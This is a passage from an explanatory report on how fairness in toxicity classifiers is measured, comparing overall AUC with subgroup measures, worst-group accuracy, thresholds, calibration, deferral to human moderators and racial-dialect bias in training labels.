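A rank correlation measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the models. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if they are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between AUC and BPSN is about 0.36 among the ten transformers. Adding the five other models with complete results raises it to about 0.79.

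Those five are older kinds of network, or a transformer designed for images, and the researchers trained them from scratch. Their AUCs run from 0.9505 to 0.9754 and their BPSN values from 0.7876 to 0.8758, so they are worse than the transformers on both measures with hardly an exception. There are 50 ways to pair one of them with one of the ten, and the AUC gap is always at least 0.0036. The model with the higher AUC also has the higher BPSN in 49 of the 50. (The exception is DistilBERT, which loses narrowly to a much simpler network.)

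Among the ten transformers, 43 pairs have different AUCs. In 16 of those pairs, more than a third, the model with the higher AUC has the lower BPSN, so choosing by AUC would select the model with more false alarms.

Overall AUC is more closely related to Subgroup AUC than to BPSN, with a rank correlation of about 0.82 among the same ten models. A model that is better at using the rest of a sentence will probably also be better at distinguishing abuse of Muslims from ordinary talk about them. BPSN depends on that ability too, but also on how high the model scores all comments about a group, which barely affects overall AUC.

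These correlations are based on only ten models. Duchêne and colleagues report one result per model, without error bars, and retraining a model would have given slightly different numbers. With so few models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so 0.36 is compatible with no link or with a fairly strong link obscured by noise. The AUC column also covers labels such as threats, which the subgroup measures don't cover, and that may have weakened the correlation further.

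The table is therefore better evidence that models with almost the same AUC can differ noticeably in BPSN than that AUC and false alarms are unrelated, for which it is poor evidence.

### Evidence that better detection reduces bias

Kumar and Kumar (2021), in *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection*, reached the more optimistic conclusion that models better at detecting toxicity tended to have less bias. They trained 24 models on the 2019 contest data. Half were convolutional networks, which look for short patterns of words, and half were LSTMs, which read a comment in order. They also varied the size of the networks and how they represented words.

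Kumar and Kumar find a very strong correlation, about 0.96. They acknowledge that this may be because their bias metric includes overall AUC.

But that overlap explains very little of the correlation. If overall AUC makes up a quarter of each bias score, as in the 2019 formula, removing it lowers the correlation only to about 0.95. At least for these models, then, better detection does go with higher scores on the other three parts combined.

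The two studies are easier to reconcile when they use the same kind of measure. Averaging Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC for each of the ten transformers gives a combined score. Its rank correlation with AUC is about 0.87, compared with 0.36 for BPSN alone. The combined score rises when a model improves generally, but a model that misses less abuse and raises more false alarms gains on one part of the score and loses on another. Kumar and Kumar are right about the combined score, but that doesn't mean a higher-scoring model wrongly flags fewer comments about a given group.

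Their models also covered a wider range, with AUCs from 0.9518 to 0.9634, about four times the span of the ten transformers.

The results for single identities are less encouraging. Here are two of their largest models, which use the same word representation:

| Measure | Convolutional network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.9614 | 0.9627 |
| Subgroup AUC, black | 0.8454 | 0.8731 |
| Subgroup AUC, Jewish | 0.9235 | 0.9365 |
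| Subgroup AUC, gay or lesbian | 0.8628 | 0.8626 |
| Subgroup AUC, mental illness | 0.9239 | 0.9179 |

The LSTM is clearly better on comments about black people, no better on comments about gay people and slightly worse on comments about mental illness. (These are also single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.)

Kumar and Kumar then trained the LSTM to predict types of abuse, such as threats, as well as toxicity. This raised its overall AUC by 0.0026, more than the gap between bronze and first place in 2018. But they report that BPSN AUC improved for only six of the nine identities.

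### Worst-group accuracy

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) judged models by the group on which they performed worst in *WILDS*, a set of ten datasets for testing whether models still work when the mix of data changes. One of the ten is a version of Jigsaw's Civil Comments.

Koh and colleagues replaced the 2019 score after discussing it with its designers. They wanted something simpler and thought subgroup AUCs could be misleading. A model can rank comments well within each group and still need a different threshold for each group, while a site normally uses a single threshold for everyone.

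Their replacement splits the comments about each of eight identities into toxic and non-toxic, which makes 16 groups. A model's score is its accuracy in the group where it does worst. Without the split by label, a model could score 85% accuracy on each of two identities while missing abuse of one and wrongly flagging harmless comments about the other.

The team also enlarged the small groups in the test set. It moved in comments from the training data, which tripled the test set to 133,782 comments. It also merged several identities into "LGBTQ" and combined Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist into "other religions". It dropped mental illness, which had too few comments. Every remaining group has at least 500 comments.

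Comments about transgender people, which the 2019 score left out, now count towards the LGBTQ group. But far more of the comments in that group are about gay people, so a model could fail badly on the ones about transgender people without much effect on its score.

### A lower average and a better worst group

Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT in several ways, five times each, and tested all the models on the same comments. Figures after ± are standard deviations across the five runs.

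| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.2% ± 0.1 | 56.0% ± 3.6 |
| Equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments | 89.8% ± 0.4 | 69.2% ± 0.9 |
| Group DRO, two groups | 90.2% ± 0.3 | 69.1% ± 1.8 |
| Group DRO, four groups | 89.9% ± 0.5 | 70.0% ± 2.0 |

Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all comments, so it can leave a small group with a high penalty if that slightly lowers the penalty on a large group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) tracks the average penalty in each group and gives more weight to the group with the highest. The two-group version separates toxic from non-toxic comments. The four-group version also separates comments that mention black people from those that don't.

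Standard training would lead a leaderboard based on average accuracy by at least two percentage points, but it does worst on the weakest group by 13 points or more. This gap is far too large to be due to chance.

Average accuracy is a particularly weak measure here because only about 11% of the comments are toxic. A model that flagged nothing would be correct on about 89% of them, nearly as many as Group DRO, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

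However, the improvement came with a 2.3-point drop in average accuracy, or about 3,100 more mistakes on this test set.

Balancing toxic and non-toxic comments in training achieves nearly all of the gain without using any information about identity. The standard model did worst on toxic comments about other religions, catching only 57.4% of them. Training on more examples of toxic comments makes a model flag more comments, much as lowering the threshold would. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from a change in how much the model flags, which might hardly affect AUC.

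The balanced models had a different problem. These are the error rates for the two-group version of Group DRO:

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments wrongly flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 27.8% | 20.4% |
| White | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| LGBTQ | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Muslim | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Other religions | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| Male | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Female | 10.0% | 26.3% |
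| Christian | 7.4% | 30.8% |

The model wrongly flags harmless comments about black people nearly four times as often as harmless comments about Christians. The test set has 3,335 harmless comments about black people and 12,101 about Christians, so each group produces about 900 false flags. Worst-group accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, because the model's lowest average accuracy is on toxic comments about Christians.

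Koh and colleagues noticed the false alarms on comments about black people and introduced the four-group version to reduce them. It slightly improved results for comments about black people, but results got worse for some other groups, including harmless comments about LGBTQ people. A version with 512 groups, one for every combination of label and identities, did about as well as the others.

They also point out that comments mentioning some groups may be harder to classify. If raters disagree more about comments that mention black people, no model will match their labels as closely on those comments. Part of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy could therefore come from the labels.

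When the team retrained the standard model, its average accuracy hardly changed, but its worst-group accuracy varied by several points. A study that trains each model once, as Duchêne and colleagues did, may therefore get a reliable overall score but a much less reliable worst-group score.

Some later methods improve worst-group accuracy without lowering average accuracy. In February 2026, LEIA ranked first on Wizwand's *Toxicity Detection on CivilComments (test)*, an online listing of published results, with 71.6% accuracy in the worst group and 91.4% on average. Standard training reached 63.2% and 85.4%. DPE reached 69.9% in the worst group but only 82.2% on average. The listing's average for standard training is well below the 92.2% in WILDS, so the set-up was evidently different and only comparisons within the listing are meaningful.

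### Equally accurate models that flag different comments

Two models can be equally accurate but make different decisions about many individual comments. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens when models differ only in their random seed, which sets some of the starting values and the order of the training examples. They trained one language model 40 times on the same data, each time with a different seed, then discarded five models that were statistically worse than a published reference model.

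The remaining 35 models were about equally accurate, but on 34% of the test texts, at least two of them disagreed. That figure partly reflects the number of models, because adding models makes a disagreement more likely. Two models picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of texts. They can disagree this often and still be about equally accurate if each is right in about half of the disagreements.

In a second set of 16 models, trained on Jigsaw data, there were 24% of texts on which at least two models disagreed. Each pair of models disagreed on 6.9% of texts on average.

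These rates would probably be lower on ordinary news comments, because Gomez and colleagues used collections of texts that researchers had built to be difficult, including hateful remarks with no offensive words. Unitary's three Detoxify models classified only about 55% to 65% of such texts correctly, even though one of them nearly matches the winning AUC from 2018. Models disagreed most where human annotators had also disagreed, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since models also gave conflicting decisions on some texts that every annotator had labelled the same way.

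The models also gave conflicting decisions more often for texts attacking some groups than others. In the first set of models, 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people received conflicting decisions, compared with about 30% of texts attacking women or men. In the set trained on Jigsaw data, racist texts received conflicting decisions more than twice as often as texts attacking women or men.

Gomez and colleagues consider the randomness itself a harm. They compare it to a judge flipping a coin, and argue that people are entitled to a decision based on rules even when the coin gives the right answer. A moderator could defend the randomness on the grounds that any system has to decide borderline cases somehow, but that defence is weaker for texts on which all the annotators agreed.

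The results show that a choice with no effect on accuracy can decide whether a particular comment stays up. Conflicts can go in either direction, though, so they aren't evidence that any of the 35 models raised more false alarms about LGBTQ people than another.

Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work on choosing the fairest model from a set of equally good ones. A team could train the same classifier ten times, check each version's false alarms on comments about each group, and keep the version that treats the groups most evenly, with little or no loss of accuracy. The team would need to confirm the choice on a second set of comments, because the best of ten results may owe a lot to luck when few comments are about a group.

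### Fifty-six language models

Moderators increasingly use general language models, which can judge a comment without any special training. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) lists results for 56 of these models from HELM, a Stanford benchmark. Each model classified 2,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset as toxic or not. Half the comments mention black people and half mention white people, and 29.4% are toxic.

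Kher and colleagues report each model's accuracy and its flag-rate gap, the difference between the shares of comments it flags as toxic in the two halves. If a model flags 40% of the comments about black people and 30% of the comments about white people, the gap is ten percentage points.

More accurate models had slightly smaller gaps, with a rank correlation of −0.24. This weak correlation depends heavily on four models with an accuracy of exactly 70.6% and a gap of zero, and falls to −0.10 without them. A model that called every comment harmless would get the same results, because 70.6% of the comments are harmless and it would flag no comments in either group.

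Only six of the 56 models were more accurate than that. The top two had accuracies of 72.2% and 72.0%, but the first had a gap of 9.1 points and the second, Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, had a gap of 23.1. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and many had never been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison is a poor guide to current models. But it does show that models with nearly the same accuracy can have very different gaps.

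A flag-rate gap is not a gap in errors, because it ignores whether the flagged comments are toxic. Suppose each half of a test has 1,000 comments, 300 of them toxic, and a model flags 300 in each half:

| Comments mentioning | Toxic comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Black people | 150 | 150 | 21% |

The flag-rate gap is zero, although the model makes no mistakes about white people and 300 mistakes about black people.

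A more accurate model can also have a larger gap between subgroups in how often it flags comments. In the WILDS test set, 31.5% of comments about black people are toxic, compared with 28.2% of comments about white people. A perfect classifier would have a gap of about three points, while a model that flagged nothing would have none.

Kher and colleagues mainly study a method that learns which model to use as new cases arrive. It scores each model by its accuracy minus a chosen multiple of the gap. When the multiple is zero, the model with 72.2% accuracy scores highest. When it is above 0.3, the four models that appear to flag nothing score highest, so an organisation that gave more weight to this measure of fairness would end up with no moderation.

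### Newer language models as moderators

Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, tested three much newer models and measured errors directly. They gave each model a written policy and had it sort 500 social media posts into hate speech, merely offensive posts and normal ones. Their false positive rate is the share that the model labeled hate speech among non-hateful posts mentioning a minority or other tracked group. Some of those posts were still offensive, so this rate differs slightly from the one in the toxicity contests.

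They then added a "playbook" of about ten rules, most of them exceptions to the policy. A stronger model had written these rules after analyzing the mistakes on 480 other posts. Their overall score, macro-F1, combines missed and false labels into one score for each of the three categories, then averages the three scores.

| System | Macro-F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, policy only | 52.89 | 54.7% |
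| Gemma 4, policy only | 58.34 | 48.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, policy only | 58.88 | 40.9% |
| GLM-5.2 with playbook | 67.85 | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with playbook | 68.35 | 16.8% |

The large gains in Macro-F1 came with far fewer false positives, as with the large AUC gaps in the study by Duchêne and colleagues. Small differences were again less informative. The two systems with playbooks differ by only half a point in Macro-F1, but GLM-5.2 wrongly labeled 36 of the 137 non-hateful posts as hate speech, compared with 23 for Gemini.

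The overall false positive rate can also fall without falling for every group. With a different playbook, written by Claude Opus 5.5, the Gemini model's Macro-F1 rose by 7.6 points and its overall false positive rate fell from 40.9% to 26.3%. But its rate for non-hateful posts mentioning African people stayed at 60.9%. That figure is rough because there were only 23 such posts, but the problem would not have been visible from the overall rate alone.

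The playbooks reduced false positives on these posts because the models' main fault was labeling too many of them hate speech. On a second dataset, made up largely of posts with implied stereotypes, Badhe and Tiwari found that the Gemini model's main fault was missing hateful posts, so its playbook contained more rules for catching them. Accuracy rose from 73% to 80% and Macro-F1 by 4.2 points, but the false positive rate for posts about the tracked groups also rose, from 7.4% (two of 27 posts) to 18.5% (five of 27). That is too few posts to say how large the effect is, but rules written to catch more hate speech could easily have caused the increase.

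## Do subgroup AUCs show what happens when comments are removed?

Subgroup AUCs only partly show what happens when comments are removed. They measure how well a model ranks comments, but a site acts on comments whose scores cross a threshold. A model can improve its BPSN AUC for a group and still wrongly flag more comments about that group at the site's threshold.

### Equal AUCs, unequal false alarms

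Here are invented scores from two models for the same ten comments, five toxic ones that don't mention Muslims and five harmless ones that do.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic background comments | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 |
| Harmless comments about Muslims | 0.97, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.64, 0.62, 0.60, 0.58, 0.56 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate at a threshold of 0.7 | 20% | 0% |
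| False positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 20% | 100% |

Model A scores one harmless comment above all five toxic ones. Model B scores all five harmless comments above only the lowest-scoring toxic one. Both models therefore get 20 of the 25 pairs right. A site with a threshold of 0.7 would prefer model B, which flags no harmless comments about Muslims at that threshold, but at 0.5 model B flags all of them.

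The same thing can happen when one model has equal AUCs for two groups. Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, show that equal AUCs guarantee equal error rates only at some threshold that isn't known in advance. In their example, a bank's model is equally likely to rank a reliable borrower from either group above an unreliable one. At a threshold of 0.72, the bank turns away 20% of the reliable borrowers in each group. At 0.85, it turns away 30% in one group and 60% in the other.

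### Shifts that the AUCs miss

When Borkan and colleagues raised all of a group's simulated scores slightly, Subgroup and BNSP AUC were 1.0 and BPSN AUC was 0.99, because nearly every toxic comment still scored higher than every harmless one.

Their average equality gap detects such shifts by comparing comments with the same label:

Average equality gap = (probability that a comment about the group outscores a background comment) − 0.5

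One version of the gap uses only harmless comments, and the other uses only toxic ones. Both range from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither comments about the group nor background comments tend to score higher. In the simulation both gaps were 0.42, so a harmless comment about the group scored higher than a harmless background comment in 92% of pairs.

Whether a shift in a group's scores does any harm depends on the threshold. Suppose harmless comments score around 0.35 if they are about the group and around 0.20 otherwise, and all toxic comments score above 0.65. A threshold of 0.5 would classify every comment correctly. But a cautious site that sends everything above 0.3 to a moderator would hold back most harmless comments about the group and few other harmless comments. Borkan and colleagues accept that a shift like this may not matter in every use.

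The gap can also miss a problem. In another simulation, the group's scores were more spread out than the background's but had the same average. All the AUCs were 1.0 and both gaps were within 0.02 of zero, but a very high or very low threshold would treat the group differently.

On Jigsaw's template sentences, the gap shows less improvement in Perspective than BPSN AUC does. Between the first and sixth models, BPSN AUC for "gay" rose from 0.57 to 0.84, but the gap for harmless sentences only fell from 0.48 to 0.47. In the sixth model, a harmless sentence containing "gay" still received a higher toxicity score than a harmless background sentence about 97% of the time. For "black", BPSN AUC was nearly perfect in both models, but the gap grew from 0.26 to 0.32.

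Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, found a similar pattern on real comments. They trained BERT models in several ways on Civil Comments, using mostly machine-made labels, and averaged the results over 13 identities. Overall AUC ranged from 0.942 to 0.949, and the models with higher overall AUCs also had higher Subgroup and BPSN AUCs. But these models were about as likely as the others to score a harmless comment about an identity above a harmless background comment, which happened 67.7% to 68.2% of the time across all the models.

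An average equality gap of zero doesn't make a model useful, though. Nanda and colleagues point out that a model that assigned scores at random would achieve it.

### A better BPSN AUC without fewer errors

In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Mokshit Surana directly compared AUCs with decisions. Surana took 200,000 comments from Civil Comments and used 160,000 to train DistilBERT and 20,000 to test it. The study compared standard training with reweighting and with Group DRO, the worst-group method from WILDS. Reweighting gives more weight to comments in small groups, such as toxic comments about Muslims, up to a maximum weight of 50.

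| Measure | Standard | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| BPSN AUC, white | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BPSN AUC, black | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.839 |
| BPSN AUC, gay or lesbian | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| BPSN AUC, Muslim | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.894 |
| BNSP AUC, white | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |

Surana resampled the test comments 1,000 times to get 95% intervals. Both alternatives improved BPSN AUC for all eight identities by more than chance would explain. Reweighting also lowered overall AUC by 0.014 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.019). A drop of that size would have put the winner of the 2018 contest below the median entry, so a leaderboard based on overall AUC would have favoured the standard model.

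The model without reweighting might also have scored higher under the 2019 formula. Surana gives BNSP AUC for only four identities (white, Christian, female and male), because the others each had fewer than 50 toxic comments. For those four, reweighting reduced BNSP AUC by more than it increased BPSN AUC, and Subgroup AUC hardly changed. Reweighting would lower a 2019-style score based on these four identities by about 0.012.

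Reweighting looks like a success to anyone whose main concern is false alarms and who therefore relies on BPSN AUC. But the results at a threshold of 0.5 are less encouraging. The error gap in this table is the share of a group's comments that the model misclassifies, minus the same share for background comments:

| Comments mentioning | Standard | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.199 | 0.217 | 0.205 |
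| Black people | 0.167 | 0.228 | 0.147 |
| Gay or lesbian people | 0.165 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| Muslims | 0.093 | 0.069 | 0.070 |
| Men | 0.051 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Christians | 0.038 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Women | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.038 |

Reweighting widened the gap for four groups and narrowed it for three. The wider gap for white people amounts to about five of the 276 test comments that mention them, and the wider gap for black people to about nine of 146. The gaps were published without confidence intervals, and changes this small could be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that the 0.104 gain in BPSN AUC for white people did not noticeably reduce their error gap at this threshold.

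The error gap also combines false alarms with missed abuse. Some of the reweighted model's extra errors on comments about white people may be toxic comments it failed to flag, since its BNSP AUC is lower.

The study has other limits. It tests one small language model, and its groups range from 83 comments about Jewish people to 566 about women. The eight groups total 2,427 comments, but only 1,783 test comments fall outside the background, so some evidently count towards more than one group. The intervals reflect the choice of test comments but not variation between training runs, which moved worst-group accuracy by several points in WILDS. The standard model's overall AUC also fell from 0.940 to 0.564 on a different dataset of social media posts, so the results may not carry over to other sites.

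### Harmless comments with scores near 1

The scores themselves help explain how BPSN AUC could rise so much without a smaller error gap. Reweighting lowered the average score of harmless comments about these three groups but gave a few of them extremely high scores:

| Harmless comments mentioning | Average score, standard | Average score, reweighted | Above 0.9, standard | Above 0.9, reweighted | Above 0.99, reweighted |
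|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Muslims | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.5% | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| Gay or lesbian people | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.0% | 6.4% | 4.3% |

The standard model scored none of these comments above 0.99. For white people, the percentages correspond to about one harmless comment above 0.9 under standard training and 19 after reweighting. BPSN AUC still rose because many more harmless comments dropped below toxic background comments.

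One of the 19 was "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks." Its score rose from 0.68 with the standard model to 0.99 with the reweighted model. At Coral's default threshold of 0.8, only the reweighted model's score would have triggered a warning to the writer.

This comparison may make reweighting look a little worse than it is. Surana doesn't report how many harmless background comments scored above 0.9, so the reweighted model may give more extreme scores to all comments. In that case a site could raise its threshold, but some harmless comments scored above 0.99, which leaves little room to do so.

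A site could also set a separate threshold for each identity. Surana tried this with the standard model, choosing thresholds on 20,000 other comments to bring each group's error rate closer to the background's. The error gap barely changed for comments mentioning white people, from 0.199 to 0.197, and grew from 0.093 to 0.112 for those mentioning Muslims. Surana attributes this to a few harmless comments that score as high as toxic ones, so no threshold can separate them. The validation groups were also small, and a threshold chosen on a few hundred comments may not suit new ones. A site would also need to identify which group a comment mentions before it could choose the threshold.

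### Calibration by group

A well-calibrated model's scores match how often comments are toxic, so about 80% of the comments it scores at 0.8 are toxic. Calibration has no effect on AUC, but it matters to a moderator who reads 0.8 as a probability.

Researchers usually summarise miscalibration with expected calibration error. They sort comments into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its comments that are toxic. If a bin's average score is 0.7 and half its comments are toxic, its error is 0.2. They then average these errors, giving more weight to bins with more comments.

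Surana's standard model had an error of only 0.013 overall, but it was much higher for comments about identities:

| Comments | Standard | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| White people | 0.087 | 0.257 | 0.135 |
| Black people | 0.095 | 0.255 | 0.145 |
| Jewish people | 0.144 | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| Women | 0.039 | 0.094 | 0.125 |

Part of the difference under standard training comes from group size. Surana used 15 bins, so many of them held only a few of the 83 comments about Jewish people. If a bin holds five comments that each score 0.5, exactly half of them can't be toxic, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of at least 0.1 in that bin. Resampling the comments doesn't remove this problem.

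The error for white people roughly tripled after reweighting. Small group size doesn't explain the increase, since the test comments were the same. Group DRO made calibration nearly equal across groups, but only because it was badly calibrated for all of them. A benchmark that rewarded only equal calibration would rank it first.

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller difference between groups. Its DistilBERT model, also trained on Civil Comments, had a calibration error of 0.021 overall and 0.065 in its worst group. Isotonic regression, which uses held-out comments to replace each score with a better estimate of the probability that the comment is toxic, reduced the error to 0.002 overall and 0.032 in the worst group, with no loss of accuracy.

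Isotonic regression can give two comments the same score, but it never reverses their order. The correction therefore leaves AUC almost unchanged, even though it can change how many comments a site flags at a threshold of 0.8.

Surana tried to recalibrate the three models with temperature scaling, which moves all scores towards or away from 0.5 by a single adjustable amount, but the best amount was zero for each model, so the scores did not change. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can lower scores in one part of the range and raise them in another. Hansen and colleagues applied it to a model with standard training, so it might not fix a reweighted one.

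### Sending uncertain comments to moderators

Many sites let software decide the clear cases and send the rest to people. This can work well overall. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, express the accuracy of such a system as:

Combined accuracy = model accuracy + share reviewed × share of reviewed comments the model would have got wrong

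If a model is 95% accurate, moderators review 10% of comments, and the model would have misclassified 30% of those, the combined accuracy is 98%. This calculation assumes that moderators are always right. In tests, sending moderators the comments the model was least sure about worked better than sending the ones with the highest toxicity scores.

Surana tested whether every group benefits. The software kept the comments whose scores were furthest from 0.5 and passed on the others. These are the results for the standard model on the comments it kept:

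| Comments the model decides | Overall error rate | Error gap, white | Error gap, Muslim | Error gap, female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 0.199 | 0.093 | 0.036 |
| 90% | 2.41% | 0.131 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 80% | 1.26% | 0.135 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| 70% | 0.75% | 0.114 | 0.037 | 0.001 |

Deferral nearly closed the gap for comments about women and greatly reduced it for comments about Muslims. But when the model decided 70% of comments, it still got about 12% of those about white people wrong, compared with less than 1% of background comments.

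Deferral removes errors only if the model gives uncertain scores to the comments it gets wrong. A harmless background comment scored at 0.55 goes to a moderator, who can correct the mistake. But the software may treat a harmless comment about white people scored at 0.91 as a clear case and not send it to a moderator.

Surana attributes the remaining errors, which no moderator would see, to harmless comments with high scores, but more of them are probably toxic comments that the model missed. Under standard training, only about one harmless comment about white people scored above 0.9. Most comments score near zero, so the 30% that went to moderators probably included nearly everything between 0.1 and 0.9. The remaining errors would then be mostly toxic comments about white people that scored below 0.1.

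Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found the same general problem in five datasets, including Civil Comments, in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). Average accuracy rose as their standard models classified fewer cases, but accuracy in the worst group rose much less or fell, because that group had an unusually large share of confident mistakes.

The two studies disagree about Group DRO. Jones and colleagues found that deferral improved worst-group accuracy in models trained with it, while Surana found that the overall error rate rose as the model deferred more. Jones and colleagues used only four groups, based on toxicity and whether a comment mentioned Christianity. Surana used many more, some of them tiny, and background comments still received 83% of the group weight. Group DRO is designed to favour the worst group, so this weighting is unexpected and the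 fault may lie in Surana's training run.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that models tend to be more uncertain about under-represented groups, so deferring uncertain cases to people can widen existing differences. On a news site, more comments about such a group would have to wait for a moderator, who would decide without the model's help.

### The case for leaving out the threshold

A single threshold is still not a better basis for a leaderboard. In the invented example, model B looks perfect at a threshold of 0.7 and terrible at 0.5, which supports Borkan and colleagues' argument that a measure tied to one threshold can mislead.

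Testing at a single threshold can also hide one of the two errors. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), a general machine-learning study, as the threshold rose, the gap between groups in false positive rates fell almost to zero, while the gap in the share of positive cases missed grew almost to one. Someone who checked only false positives at a high threshold would have called the model fair.

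The effect of a fixed threshold can also change over time. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version of Perspective, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. A site that had kept its old threshold might suddenly have flagged far fewer comments.

Kivlichan and colleagues, who study moderation directly, argue that ordinary AUC doesn't measure how well a model works with moderators. But they still see value in threshold-free measures. They prefer an AUC version of their own measure to the accuracy version, partly because a model that calls nearly everything harmless can still have high accuracy.

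These are good reasons to report AUC, but they don't justify reporting only AUC. Every site that removes comments automatically has to choose a threshold, and a benchmark that ignores thresholds just leaves the problem to the sites. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that researchers often chose thresholds arbitrarily and didn't report them. Borkan and colleagues caution that their measures don't mean all thresholds will give the same results, and they leave choosing thresholds that minimise bias to future work.

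As a compromise, Vogel and colleagues propose requiring similar treatment across the thresholds people are likely to use. They tested this on data about whether defendants reoffend. A standard model gave overly high rankings to African-American defendants who did not reoffend. Training it to equalise BPSN AUC between groups largely corrected this, but slightly more of these errors remained among the top 25% of scores, where a court might set its threshold for denying bail. The researchers then penalised differences between the groups at two points in that top quarter, which made the groups' scores nearly equal throughout it, with little loss of overall AUC.

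## Do the test labels capture the people who are harmed?

The test labels only partly capture the people who are harmed. Every subgroup score depends on raters' judgments of whether a comment is toxic and which identities it mentions. If raters wrongly call a harmless comment toxic, a model scores better for flagging it. The identity labels don't cover who wrote a comment, and they leave out every group that isn't on Jigsaw's list.

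### Posts in African American English

Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, at 95% (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*). Neither sentence mentions an identity, so subgroup AUCs would not reflect the difference.

Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each of two Twitter datasets. Raters had labeled about 25,000 tweets in one dataset as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or none. A separate model estimated each tweet's dialect from its words.

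| Measure | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset: wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First dataset: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Second dataset: wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second dataset: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The first classifier made this false accusation five times as often for tweets in African American English, yet it was more accurate on them. That is possible only if raters had called nearly all of those tweets offensive. With total errors of 5.7% and a false positive rate of 46.3%, at most about 12% of the tweets can have had any other label. A model that calls almost everything in the dialect offensive will then rarely be wrong. (The tweets weren't typical, because the dataset's creators had found them by searching for terms from a hate speech database.)

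Sap and colleagues also ran both classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their own race. The first gave tweets by African American authors an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white authors. Treating this gap as bias assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, which the study didn't check. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) compared how classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets treated tweets in the two dialects, and found systematic racial bias with all five.

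Sap and colleagues tested whether the labels themselves were part of the problem by having crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets again. Some workers saw only the text, while others also saw the tweet's likely dialect or instructions to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers who saw only the text said the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. This fell to 33.1% among workers shown the dialect and 30.1% among those told to consider race.

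The label depends partly on what raters know about the writer. The experiment can't establish which answer is right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But Jigsaw's raters judged text without prompts about the writer, and a model trained to match their labels would learn the same reactions.

More recently, *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested a model trained on Jigsaw's own data: toxic-bert, the Hugging Face version of Unitary's Detoxify model for the 2018 contest. The test used 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for African American English and 0.148 for standard American English. For identity hate, the averages were 0.046 and 0.005. At every threshold between the extremes, the model flagged more of the tweets in African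 American English. The model's high overall AUC does not show this difference.

Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless, so some of the difference may come from tweets that were abusive. The dialect labels are also rough, since they came from another model. For example, one tweet in the African American English sample consists only of "Smh" ("shaking my head"). Ghimire also tested only toxic-bert, which is an old model, and not the newer version that Unitary recommends.

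### Up to ten raters and one label

Jigsaw's yes-or-no labels also discard disagreement. A comment that six of ten raters call toxic gets the same label as one that all ten call toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that raters disagreed in some way on 85% of comments.

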